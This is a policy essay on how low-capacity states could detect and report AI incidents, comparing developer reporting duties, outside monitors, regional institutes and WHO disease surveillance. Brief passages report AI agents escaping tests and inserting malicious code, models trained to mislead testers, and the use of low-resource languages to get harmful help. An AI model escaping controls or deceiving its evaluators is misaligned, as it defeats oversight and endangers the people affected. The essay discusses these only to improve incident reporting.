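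Regulators cannot easily find out for themselves. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years. Wilkinson and colleagues say that major private labs spend more than this in a single week. If Britain is outspent by this much, no plausible amount of aid will let Malawi examine a frontier model on its own. This is a point about capacity, and Wilkinson and colleagues count technical weakness among their barriers. But they belong in the willingness camp because they say the gap persists as a result of governments mostly choosing to invest in AI rather than regulate it.

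Governments have reasons not to report incidents. The United States and China both treat AI as a source of national advantage. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it could regulate at home. A frank account of a near miss would also show a rival what the other side's models can do. Many poorer states want computing power and access to AI infrastructure, so they may hesitate to annoy the suppliers. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore expect that rapid progress may come only after a crisis, as the Chernobyl disaster led to international agreement on nuclear safety.

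Their account of US policy is somewhat out of date. In March 2026 they wrote that the United States preferred to shield industry from any regulation, but seven months later the White House demanded immediate disclosure of incidents. A government that wants to hear about more incidents may still be no more willing to tell other countries about them. A defence official is designing the US process, so Ghana is unlikely to receive the reports.

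Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, argues more bluntly in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries without frontier developers cannot do much to change how American and Chinese companies build AI. The EU has a law but has repeatedly delayed enforcing it, and Leicht expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to get around it with the US government's help. He has even less faith in international agreements because he sees no way that the US would let another country dictate what it does on AI. He would rather countries without frontier developers worked on protecting themselves against misuse.

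But Leicht is writing about attempts to constrain model development, which require far more of a company than an incident report does. OpenAI's report to the EU on the Hugging Face break-in suggests that weak leverage may be enough to get a company to report an incident, though not necessarily to report it well.

Who else benefits from such a letter depends partly on a dispute that Schwab and colleagues review. One side holds that a company can satisfy the EU with extra paperwork while selling an identical model elsewhere, so European standards will not spread as they did with data protection. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that customising models for each market costs too much. For incident reporting, both could be right, because a company can send a report to Brussels and not to Accra, but is more likely to release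 a corrected model everywhere. A low-capacity state may therefore get the repair without learning of the fault, provided that the fault also caused concern in Europe.

The best evidence for the willingness view is probably the record of states with plenty of lawyers and engineers. Schwab and colleagues found no reporting duty in eight jurisdictions, including Canada and Switzerland. Only 22% of the provisions in their sample are binding. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the public bodies that do evaluate them can act on what they find. Poverty does not explain these gaps. Still, a missing law shows that a legislature has not acted, not that officials who learned of a dangerous fault would keep it to themselves.

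Some writers think Leicht underrates these states. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) develops the idea that technologically capable middle powers can mediate and certify because great powers cannot verify each other's claims about AI. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that such countries are stronger together. But a country can certify someone else's AI system only if it can inspect it, so this answer to the willingness problem requires a fair amount of capacity.

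The two views overlap. Leicht expects harm from misuse to appear first in middle powers, because their governments focus less on AI and their rich populations make good targets. Iradukunda makes a similar argument about poorer countries. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that reforms after a crisis work best when they can draw on existing monitoring systems and expertise. So even someone who expects governments to share nothing until a disaster has a reason to pay for monitoring now.

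Iluobe and Selvan show that the two explanations can be hard to separate. One reading of their findings is that AI safety is a luxury that governments short of clinics and power stations can reasonably postpone. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only partly right, because disinformation and misuse of surveillance already cause harm, and because large technology companies influence which problems governments treat as priorities. A ministry may never have hired anyone to look for AI incidents because it lacks the money or because it does not want to find them.

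### The reporter's choice

Suppose that somebody does know about an incident. A ministry, company or nurse who weighs the consequences will report it if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

*pB* > *W* + *qL*

Here *B* is what the reporter gains if the fault gets fixed, and *p* is the chance that a report leads to the fix. *W* is the cost of the work. *L* is what the reporter loses if the report backfires, for instance through a lawsuit or a lost investor, and *q* is the chance that it backfires.

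Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a repair would save the health ministry in the fever-syrup country $100,000 in hospital care. The developer has few customers who speak the language, so the ministry estimates only a 5% chance that a report will lead to a repair, for an expected benefit of $5,000. Preparing the report would take $2,000 of staff time, and a 10% chance that the publicity will drive away an investor worth $80,000 to the ministry adds an expected cost of $8,000. The total expected cost of $10,000 exceeds the expected benefit, so the ministry does not report. If the developer promises to investigate every report and the chance of a repair rises to 20%, the expected benefit becomes $20,000 and the ministry reports, although it can detect no more than before.

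The ministry's calculation leaves out the benefits to people abroad. If a repair would also be worth $1 million to families in other countries, even a 5% chance of one is worth $50,000 to them. They could pay the ministry $6,000 to report and still be much better off. Nobody makes such payments, so a ministry may rationally choose not to report something that the rest of the world badly needs to know.

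Capacity also affects this choice. Trained staff can write reports with less effort, and a developer is more likely to act on a report backed by good evidence, so spending on monitoring can make a state more willing to report. It can also make the state less willing, if a competent investigation reveals that the ministry itself approved the chatbot. Penalties matter too, because a fine for the incident discourages reporting, while a fine for hiding it encourages reporting.

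The two views predict different results if a state gets better monitoring and its incentives stay the same. If Iradukunda is right, the number of reports should rise. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, officials would know more, but other countries would hear about as much as before.

### What fifty weak monitors can catch

For one overdose to end in a report, somebody has to notice it, link it to the chatbot and decide to report it. The chance that all three happen is the product of the chances at each step, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clinic recognises the overdose 50% of the time, that somebody then links it to the chatbot 40% of the time, and that a person who knows both facts reports them 25% of the time. Then

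0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.05

and one overdose in twenty produces a report. If everyone who knew reported, the figure would rise to 20%. If clinics noticed every case and linked it correctly, but people remained as reluctant as before, it would rise to 25%. Either camp could carry out its whole programme perfectly and still miss at least three-quarters of the overdoses. Within one country, then, weakest-link reasoning is sound, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor.

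Countries that each monitor poorly can still be fairly good at detecting a shared fault together, because one report from any of them may be enough to start an investigation. Suppose a fault exists in fifty countries, and each has a 5% chance of catching it, independent of the others. The chance that all fifty miss it is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. The chance that at least one catches it is therefore about 92%, even though any one country's monitoring would look hopeless if assessed alone.

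With three affected countries, the chance of catching the fault is only about 14%. Each of the three would need roughly a 57% chance of catching it to match the fifty weak states' combined chance. If few countries speak the language in which the fault appears, detection depends heavily on those countries' own capacity, and excellent monitoring in the other 190 does not help.

The calculation for fifty countries is optimistic, because monitors in different countries tend to miss the same things. Perhaps no clinic anywhere asks patients whether they consulted a chatbot, or every institute uses the same English-language tests. Governments may also be unwilling to report for the same reason, if all fifty depend on one company and none wants to offend it. Suppose half of all faults go unreported everywhere for reasons like these, and each country has a 10% chance of reporting any one of the others.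 Each country still reports 5% of faults on average, but the fifty together now report only about 50%. Adding a hundred similar countries would barely raise that figure, though a different sort of monitor, such as a journalist who reads people's chat logs, might raise it a lot.

It also matters whether anyone believes a single report. A developer might dismiss one odd overdose and investigate only when a second country reports another.

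| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Three affected countries | Fifty affected countries |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 5% chance; one report is enough | 14% | 92% |
| Each has an independent 20% chance; one report is enough | 49% | Over 99.9% |
| Each has 5% on average, but half of faults are invisible everywhere; one report is enough | 14% | 50% |
| Each has an independent 5% chance; two countries must report | Under 1% | 72% |

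For a defect that appears everywhere, such as a model that gives the wrong dose in English, the figures support the view that a global alarm can work even if many states monitor poorly. The remaining danger is that all states have the same blind spot. For a local defect, the figures support Iradukunda and Orembo, because only a handful of countries can catch it.

The hardest cases are defects that exist everywhere but show up in only a few places. Iradukunda notes that models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data, so a person may get help with a bomb or a fraud by asking in one of them. Many such languages are African. Every copy of the model has this weakness, and a speaker in Paris could exploit it as easily as one in Kano. But if people are likely to come across it in only three countries, early warning of a global danger depends on monitoring in those three.

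## Three ways of going round missing national capacity

Training enough nurses, investigators and AI specialists in three small countries would take years, and the next fault may appear sooner. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed three ways to report faults using capacity that already exists. One is to require AI developers to report, another is to rely on people outside government and industry, and the third is for states to share specialists or borrow them from each other.

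### Make the developer report

One reason to place a duty on developers is that they may hold the relevant records. If the fever-syrup chatbot runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may have every conversation in which it recommended a tablespoon, whatever country the parent was in. An employee with a search tool and a translator could find in an afternoon a fault that three health ministries might miss for a year. Developers could therefore help most with faults that show up in only a few countries, which weak monitors are worst at detecting. The duty also needs only a handful of governments able to enforce it, because a state that enforces it on the developers it hosts may protect users who live elsewhere.

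GovAI published a detailed version of this proposal in September 2026. Its author, Zaheed Kara, wrote after AI agents had broken out of tests, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and hacked at least one major technology company. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, yet the public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. Kara recommends that lawmakers in US states and the EU:

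1. make developers report near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable attribution, so that people can tell which AI agent did something;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
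7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and see that the lessons reach the whole industry.

Attribution and data preservation would probably help low-capacity states most. If an AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados, the bank's staff may see only unfamiliar traffic, and few small countries have anyone who could trace it further. A data retention rule would help the nurse whose letter takes four months to reach the right office, because the conversation would still exist when someone read the letter.

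The first two recommendations would settle questions that existing law leaves open. Fischer and Presta doubt that the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the Act. A ministry in Malawi can hardly count on hearing about the next incident when lawyers disagree about whether the Act covered even the best-known one of the year.

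The safe harbour is harder to fit in. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both learning and accountability may need a separate reporting system for each. GovAI would instead add leniency to a compulsory scheme. This could work if companies are punished mainly for hiding incidents, but a regulator would have to work out how much leniency it can offer before companies stop taking the duty to report seriously.

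Some developers also want more reporting, in principle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 that the world needs accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the same meeting for a common definition of incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman's speech is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under a strict duty to report, because endorsing a system is easier than accepting a fine for ignoring it.

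A reporting duty enforced in California or Brussels doesn't guarantee that anyone elsewhere learns what was reported. GovAI wants lessons to spread across the industry, but that alone wouldn't keep a foreign health ministry informed. If Iradukunda is right about the EU's Code of Practice, users elsewhere would at least get the safer model. A government outside the EU could also ask companies that sign the Code for a copy of what they send to the AI Office. Some governments have already approached companies directly. Ng reports in *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster* (2026) that countries at a closed-door meeting in Singapore in October asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report faster when people use AI for cyberattacks.

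Host states may also want different kinds of incidents reported. According to Wei and Heim, China has required generative AI providers since August 2023 to give users a way to report problems, and the providers themselves must report "illegal content" to the government. That second requirement probably doesn't cover an error such as a wrong dose of fever syrup.

Even a developer that follows every reporting rule has only part of the evidence. Its records show that the chatbot gave a wrong dose but not that a child fell ill, and the clinic treating the child may not know that a chatbot was involved. Legal deadlines such as the EU's 15 days start when the company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't read complaints in a less widely spoken language may never have to report the incidents they describe. For the reporting duty to work in the country in the fever-syrup example, the developer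 would need a complaints desk that a nurse can find and write to in her own language.

### Models that no developer can watch

The developer has the records only if the model runs on the developer's computers. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a post for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers of such models struggle to observe incidents. They are especially concerned about work by University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. If criminals released such a worm, the company that trained the model would have no conversations to search.

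Suppose the charity had downloaded its model and installed it on a computer in the capital. The conversations would be on that computer, so the developer could not find the fault there or repair it. If the developer released a corrected model, the charity would still have to install it. The developer might find the same fault among customers of its own service and publish a warning, though it may not know who has copies of the model. If the charity had retrained the model on its own health leaflets, the fault might exist only in the charity's version.

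For a region with one good laboratory, open models are harder to monitor than closed ones but easier to investigate. A university in Nairobi can download an open model, reproduce the error and look for its cause without asking permission, which it cannot do with a closed model.

Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to span the whole chain of organisations that deploy a model. They also want regulators to judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can operate. The EU, California and New York instead decide whom to regulate largely by how much computing power was used to train a model. Matias and Zhang's approach would cover a small but dangerous agent that falls below every training-compute threshold.

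But in a low-capacity state, the last organisation in the chain is often local, such as a charity or a hospital. To enforce a duty on a charity, the government has to know that the chatbot exists and be able to make the charity answer questions, which is the capacity the proposal was meant to make unnecessary. Firms that rent out computers or host downloads are fewer and easier to regulate, but they would rarely know what a chatbot told its users. I cannot see how a duty on makers alone avoids this problem, and I think the objection succeeds for open models.

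### Let outsiders watch

Journalists, researchers, campaigners and victims can report an AI incident without a statute or a company's consent. The OECD's monitor searches news reports for incidents. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database accept submissions from anyone, filter them and publish the results. Outsiders can also report on governments, which neither of the other proposals handles well. If a ministry's new software wrongly stops a thousand families' welfare payments, the ministry and its supplier may both prefer to keep quiet, but a newspaper has an incentive to report it.

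Wei and Heim support wide reporting because different people know different things. They cite pesticides in the United States, where harm can reach farm workers first and consumers much later. Poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and state governments all report or share data, along with federal agencies and UN bodies. Wei and Heim expect that AI may need a similar network, since people use it in so many settings. Most of the participants in the pesticide example are public bodies or health services, so it offers only limited encouragement for the fever-syrup country. It shows how a capable state benefits from having many observers, but gives little evidence of how well reporting would work without such a state.

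The main objection to relying on outsiders is that they see only what becomes public. A crawler can find the overdose only after a journalist has written about it, and volunteers cannot describe a fault that only the developer's engineers have seen. Wei and Heim add that the existing databases lack support from industry and government. Most top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, whereas an American directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, dam engineers, professional organisations and private collections. Eight of the nine industries they studied have reporting systems besides independent databases.

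Outsiders can partly answer this by testing systems before anyone gets hurt. A UN scientific panel published a brief in November 2026 on the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A lecturer who speaks the mother's language could ask the chatbot two hundred questions about medicine over a weekend and might find the spoon error without waiting for a child to fall ill or needing the developer's cooperation.

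Testers, however, find only the faults they think to look for. Someone who asked for every dose in millilitres would conclude that the chatbot was fine. Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding its successes, can encourage it to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Testing lets outsiders rely less on the news, but it does not let them see everything that a developer or a clinic could.

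### Share specialists or borrow them

States can share a team that investigates AI incidents, so not every state needs its own. Suppose such a team costs $2 million a year, an invented figure. No small health ministry will pay that for a handful of cases, but if the African Union's 55 members split it equally, each would pay about $36,000. A shared team would also see reports from several countries, so it could notice that three overdoses had the same cause.

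In 2025, Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI safety institute, an early-warning system, tests in at least 25 African languages and an annual safety forum at African Union level. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records the Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo's argument that ASEAN, South-East Asia's regional association, needs institutions to sustain AI governance. He also said that regulations exist only on paper without dedicated agencies to enforce them. For a state with no AI agency, his first point supports relying on a regional institute, but his second suggests the limits of doing so. A regional institute could identify the spoon error, but someone in the country would still have to make the charity switch off its chatbot.

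Reliance takes fewer resources, because one regulator uses another's findings. But a ministry in Ghana that relies on the British AI institute needs access to the institute's findings, and those findings have to hold in Ghana. They may not if the tests were in English. Reliance is therefore most useful for faults that appear everywhere, which fifty weak monitors also have a fair chance of catching on their own.

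The existing network of AI institutes could spread such findings. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), signed on 9 November 2026, governments and companies recognised that the network can make test methods and results more comparable and accessible across regions. They agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a public repository. But test results are not incident reports, and officials may well class the most alarming results as sensitive. Kenya's institute is the network's only African member, so the network adds little local knowledge of most African countries.

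The Paris text is much more tentative on incidents. The signatories commit themselves to information sharing, reporting and early warning, and call rapid alert systems essential, but they only see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The exchange they describe is between governments and companies, and covers cyber incidents, loss of control and other signs of serious harm. It doesn't include a nurse who reports an overdose, and a single overdose might not count as a sign of serious harm anyway. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported the view of the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth, which seems fair on incident reporting.

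Six countries signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl listed nine the next day, and the three additions included Sierra Leone, by far the poorest of them. By 23 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and government, allAfrica reported.

Small states could also bargain for reports as customers. At a UN summit in Bridgetown that month, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that buyers of AI should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". Macron suggested making acceptance of the Paris principles a condition of access to markets. A government could add a duty to report incidents to the same contract without new legislation. One country with a few thousand paying users may be refused,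 so it would do better to buy jointly with its neighbours. This would cover only the systems that governments buy, so it would have missed the charity's chatbot, which was free.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has also proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building. Participants in Bridgetown suggested shared regional pools of processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Processors would help an African institute test open models, but they would not help a nurse recognise an overdose, and none of the shared bodies can recognise it for her. The main weakness of borrowed capacity is that the specialists depend on somebody local to bring them cases.

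### Singapore's reporting pilot

The most concrete proposal for sharing incident reports grew out of a declaration of 21 September 2026. Its signatories called for shared reporting of serious safety incidents and for countries in all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI. The first signatories, listed in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), were leaders or foreign ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries include Kenya, South Africa, Moldova and Kazakhstan, but not the United States or China.

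On 28 October, Norway and Finland hosted a virtual meeting of the European Commission and 22 countries, where Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Wong said that what people know about the safety of frontier models comes from the developers, although governments and businesses also encounter serious failures and near misses when they use the models. Many of these cases trigger no existing duty to report.

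EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes a plan in which interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then explore ways to collect and exchange reports securely, and find out what works before considering a wider scheme. Small groups from different regions could lead the practical work. Taking part would be voluntary, and exchanges would respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities.

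Little has visibly followed. Finland and Norway said after the meeting that experts from interested countries would discuss ways to improve AI safety, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. The Paris Declaration, twelve days later, does not mention the pilot. Guterres did say in Bridgetown that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. Xinhua reported that he wants governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year.

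No low-capacity state has publicly joined the pilot, and the September declaration did not commit its signatories to joining. Kenya and South Africa are plausible candidates, but Kenya has an AI institute and South Africa is far from the weakest state in Africa. Countries with less capacity may have nobody to send to the expert talks. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI in July had never before taken part in any discussion of the subject.

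Wei and Heim describe reporting systems by seven design choices, and the pilot has settled only some of them:

| Design choice | GovAI's duty on developers | Public databases | Singapore's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, with some accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers, to US state and EU authorities | Anyone, to the database | Governments, businesses and other users; recipient undecided |
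| Type of incident | Failures of frontier models, including in internal use | Whatever people submit or publish | Serious failures; categories undecided |
| Harm or near miss | Both | Both, if somebody discloses them | Both |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No | No |
| Reporter's identity | Known to the authority | Varies | Undecided |
| What follows a report | Investigation if serious, repair plan, shared lessons | Publication | Exchange between participants; the rest undecided |

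The pilot would suit the fever-syrup country in one respect, because it starts with users rather than the developer's records. A hospital could report the wrong dose even if the child recovered, and even if the charity ran its own copy of the model. But someone would have to collect the hospital's report, and with the United States absent, the participants would have little power to make American developers investigate it. The European Commission would be the exception if it joined, because its AI Office can fine those developers.

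### Where the views part

Iradukunda and the supporters of these proposals disagree most about whether weak national monitoring delays the global alarm at all. Iradukunda thinks it does. Those who trust developers' records or foreign laboratories would answer that the alarm will come from them, and that weak monitoring mainly makes the statistics less reliable. Looking at who raised past alarms, and how long after the first case, would settle the question.

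Views also differ on how much of the work others can take over. A state without investigators loses fairly little if foreign investigators can find the cause from a company's records and a copy of the model. But if they need to know the local language, the clinic and the spoons in the mother's kitchen, they can't begin without local help.

Placing the duty to report on the maker raises a different problem, because a company may not fully report its own failures to a distant regulator when nobody near the harm can check. GovAI evidently doubts that companies will, since it wants independent investigations of the serious cases.

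Outsiders miss many incidents, and how much this matters depends on which ones they miss. If the hidden incidents resemble the published ones, even a modest collection will reveal most kinds of fault. But Orembo and Iradukunda suspect that the hidden incidents are of a different kind, in which case collecting more stories about deepfakes will not reveal faults in welfare software.

All of these proposals also need someone who knows about an incident to report it. Wilkinson and colleagues would expect many people to stay silent even if they had a good form, a secure channel and a laboratory ready to help.

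## Does weak national monitoring delay the global alarm? Evidence from disease surveillance

Governments have faced this problem with infectious disease for much longer than with AI. An outbreak in a country with few laboratories can reach other continents within weeks, and that country may not recognise it or may choose not to announce it. Health researchers have measured the delays in recognising and announcing hundreds of outbreaks. Nobody has done this for AI incidents on a similar scale, so disease offers the best available test of Iradukunda's view that weak monitoring in one country leaves other countries without warning.

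### What governments must tell WHO

The International Health Regulations are the law on reporting outbreaks across borders. Governments rewrote them in 2005, largely because of SARS, a severe respiratory disease that reached 29 countries. On 11 February 2003 the Chinese health ministry reported 300 cases to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. The ministry later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun in mid-November 2002, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. The new Regulations took effect in June 2007 and bind nearly every state.

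Each state has a focal point, an office that must be able to answer WHO at any hour. Article 6 of the amended text (in the Council of the EU's copy) requires each state to assess events on its territory. Within 24 hours of the assessment, the state must notify WHO of any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal name for a danger that may need a coordinated international response.

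Annex 2 defines those events. States must always report smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype, even if there is only one patient and no evidence that the patient infected anyone else. For other events, including those with an unknown cause, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. The state must notify if at least two of the answers are yes. The last question is awkward because it requires officials to consider that an honest report may hurt their economy, as South Africa found when travel bans followed its report of the Omicron variant.

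Under Annex 1, national officials should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. A government that follows the rules tells WHO within about three days of hearing from a clinic. No deadline covers the period before the clinic reports, when people are already ill but nobody has recognised the disease.

To shorten that period, Annex 1 also lists core capacities that every state must build, from local health workers who can spot an unusual number of deaths to a national team that can investigate. Governments had until June 2012 to build them. Most asked for two more years, and many then asked for another two. The Regulations set no penalty for missing the deadline. Since 2007, a state without a working laboratory has had the same duty to notify as Germany, but it can report only the outbreaks it knows about.

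Amendments that WHO (2024) sent to governments in September 2024 took effect a year later. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and put more weight on fair access to vaccines, tests and medicines. Eleven states rejected them, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, an article for the campaign group Third World Network. Ramakrishnan says a major dispute in the negotiations was over international aid paying for surveillance, which donors tend to want, while neglecting the capacity to respond. This matters for reporting because a ministry has more reason to send a notification if it expects to receive vaccines afterward than if it expects only questions.

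### Reports from outside government

Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets WHO use reports from sources outside government, such as doctors, charities or newspapers. WHO must ask the state concerned to verify the report, and Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to send at least a first reply. If the state turns down WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO may tell other countries what it knows, so a government can delay the alarm but not veto it. Informants take a risk, however, because WHO may keep their names confidential only where it can justify doing so.

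WHO can also check reports itself. Hamblion, Saad and colleagues (2023), in *Global public health intelligence*, explain that WHO has a local presence in 147 countries, territories and areas, and can report on an event while the official answer is still pending. In their example, an analyst at headquarters reads a news article about unexpected deaths from fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. The analyst suspects cholera, finds that it is rare in that province, and asks WHO's country office to check. The office confirms the story with the health ministry the next day, and the government sends its formal notification after that.

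Event-based surveillance finds events through news, rumours and informal reports rather than routine statistics. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) describes three of the main systems. ProMED is a reporting service whose expert moderators collect accounts from local observers, the media and officials. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) sorts online news in nine languages, and the largely automated HealthMap covers fifteen. GPHIN dates from 1997 and HealthMap from 2006 (Morgan, 2025). WHO's platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), followed in 2017 and monitors about 15,000 public sources in near real time, according to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*.

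People still have to read what the software finds. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* reports that South Korea's disease control agency collected 99,945 items through EIOS from June to October 2023. Its staff kept 2,844 as signals and identified 425 events that could threaten the country, or one for every 235 items. A ministry with two epidemiologists could not sustain that much screening for long, although it could rely on a neighbour's or WHO's analysts for much of the work.

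WHO has said for years that more than 60% of outbreak reports first reach it through informal sources. The figure is old, and governments have become faster since the early days of these surveillance systems. Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012) found in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* that official sources improved over the period they studied. The percentage is also hard to interpret because a newspaper report published a day before the ministry's counts the same as one that exposes a cover-up.

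In 2025, WHO assessed 472 events with possible international consequences and substantiated 396 of them, Ramakrishnan reports. It sent governments 255 requests for verification and received answers to 61% of them within 24 hours. Ramakrishnan criticizes WHO for not saying what happened to the other hundred or so. The omission matters because a reply can be slow when an office is short of staff or when officials are embarrassed, and these problems need different remedies.

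Outside reports help most when somebody local already knows that something is wrong. A reporter in the provincial capital can write about a row of new graves before the ministry hears of them. But if the families think malaria caused the deaths, the reporter may find nothing unusual to write about.

### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (2010), Chan, Brewer and colleagues used WHO's public outbreak reports from 1996 to 2009 to estimate when each outbreak began, when it was discovered and when the public first heard about it. Discovery became faster by 7.3% a year and public communication by 6.2%. Brewer later told the medical news service MDedge that the median time to discovery fell from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008.

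Kluberg and colleagues extended the series to 2014, for a total of 347 outbreaks. The median delay was 20 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. In Africa the medians were 27 and 43 days, compared with 5 and 19 days in the Western Pacific, a WHO region that includes China, Japan and Australia.

In both Africa and the Western Pacific, the public heard about outbreaks roughly two weeks after discovery, judging by a simple subtraction of the medians. Most of the difference between the two regions therefore seems to arise before anyone knows there is an outbreak, which supports the argument for building capacity first. The comparison is rough because the regions have different diseases and region is a poor proxy for capacity. Europe's median time to discovery was 20 days, not far below Africa's, though that figure is based on only 25 outbreaks.

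The same data give some support to the view that unwillingness to report causes delays. Kluberg and colleagues divided the outbreaks into four groups by how democratic the country was. In the least democratic group, the median time to discovery was only 10 days, but the public heard after about 32. In the most democratic group, discovery took 17 days and the public heard after 23. Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend across all four groups, so this is weak evidence at best, but it fits the earlier finding that countries with a freer press and more internet use have shorter reporting delays.

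The legal duty to notify may have helped less than one would hope. Discovery was much faster after the Regulations took effect in June 2007. But when Kluberg and colleagues split the data at other years, the improvement was greatest around 2005, two years before the law applied. Public communication did not become significantly faster after 2007. Fear of another SARS outbreak explains the timing at least as well as the new rules do.

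These two studies include only outbreaks that WHO eventually reported, so an outbreak that killed thirty people in a remote district and ended without being recognised would be missing from the data. The true delays in places with weak monitoring are probably longer than the studies found.

Later studies of Africa are more encouraging. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens et al., 2020) examined 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019. The median time before national authorities learned of an outbreak fell from 14 days to 4. The median was 9 days in low-income countries and 8 in the others, so national income made almost no difference. Poor countries can evidently learn to find outbreaks about as quickly as richer neighbours, at least among the outbreaks they record. Six countries in the region, including Eritrea and Equatorial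 Guinea, recorded no outbreaks in those three years, which may be partly because they missed some.

As detection improved, the median time governments took to notify WHO of a detected outbreak rose from one day in 2017 to four in 2019. Impouma and colleagues do not establish why. Governments may have been detecting more small outbreaks that seemed less urgent, or they may have become more cautious. Four days is still short compared with the weeks that many outbreaks had once gone undetected.

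In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 41 events from 2018 to 2022 with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to find the causes of delay. The 7-1-7 target is to detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify a health authority within one more day, and complete the first response within another seven. Detection was on time in 54% of the events, notification in 71% and the response in 49%. Only 27% met all three deadlines. The officials chose the events themselves, so the percentages may not be typical of those countries.

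Of 41 obstacles to detection, 25 arose in clinics or communities and only three at national level. The most common obstacle was that health workers did not suspect the disease, with laboratory delays a distant second. The reason officials gave most often for late notifications was that whoever detected the event had not told the relevant authority.

Thailand has since applied the target nationwide. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025. Half of them met all three targets, but none of those in hotels did. Officials reported 73% of all events on time, and 95% of those involving diseases on Thailand's list of dangerous diseases. However, they detected only 71% of the listed-disease events on time, compared with 85% of all events. A list of named diseases may therefore help people report a disease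 quickly once they have recognised it, but not help them recognise it.

The newest African figures suggest that delays persist despite progress. Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, asked governments about 83 outbreaks in 2024. In 40% of them, the first patient reached a health facility in under three days, the regional standard. In an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, this took 18 days. Officials reported 73% of the outbreaks within a day.

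| Study | Outbreaks or events | What counted as detection | Median days to detection | Median days to telling others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
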